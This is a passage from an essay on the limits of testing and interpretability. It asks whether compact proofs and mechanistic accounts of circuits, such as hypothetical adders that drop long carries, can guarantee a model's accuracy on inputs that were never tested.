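Random testing would give a more precise estimate of the same accuracy. Gross and colleagues estimated by sampling that these networks are right about 99.5 per cent of the time, and 10,000 random inputs would measure that figure to within about 0.15 points, with 95 per cent confidence. The proof's advantage is that its guarantee is certain. But it doesn't establish claim 3, because it allows for failures on up to 11.6 per cent of inputs. It also covers only inputs of one fixed length, unlike the proofs about Papazov and colleagues' much simpler extracted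 controllers.

### Is an account of the mechanism just another finite test?

Researchers usually check their account of a mechanism by running the model, which they can do only finitely many times. Nikankin and colleagues found their circuit with 100 prompts per operation and checked it with 100 more, all of which the model had answered correctly. A sceptic could say that the circuit explains those prompts but the model might do something else on the next one. The quus problem would then apply to explanations as well as answers.

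This objection is right about many circuits. Suppose researchers studied the adder that loses carries through five columns in a row, using 100 random ten-digit sums. The chance that any of the sums contained such a carry would be only about 0.2 per cent, so their account of how it adds could fit everything they saw and still leave out the fault. If they kept only sums the adder got right, they could never see the fault. A faithfulness of 0.96 doesn't rule out such a fault either, because the components they left out might matter only on rare inputs.

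The objection doesn't apply to compact proofs. Gross and colleagues prove that their calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design. If their understanding of a network is wrong, the guarantee will be weak, but it won't be false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations obtained by other methods, since a good explanation should lead to a short proof with a tight bound.

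Even without a proof, an explanation of how a model computes can rule out rival explanations if it shows that the model uses the same step in many places. Suppose researchers find that an adder applies the same parameters to every column and passes a single carry from each column to the next. A rule that fails only when a carry has crossed five columns would then need some way to count columns. Showing that no other information passes between columns would exclude that rule for sums of every length, but merely failing to notice a counter would not. He and Wu's shift test checks for this kind of dependence on a count by directly changing a counter or step number.

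An account of how a model computes can also reveal a fault that ordinary tests would miss. If researchers found that an adder works out each carry from only the four columns to the right, they could predict that it would miss carries that start further away. They would then try 9,999,999,999 + 1, and a wrong answer would refute claim 3 even if their account was wrong in some details.
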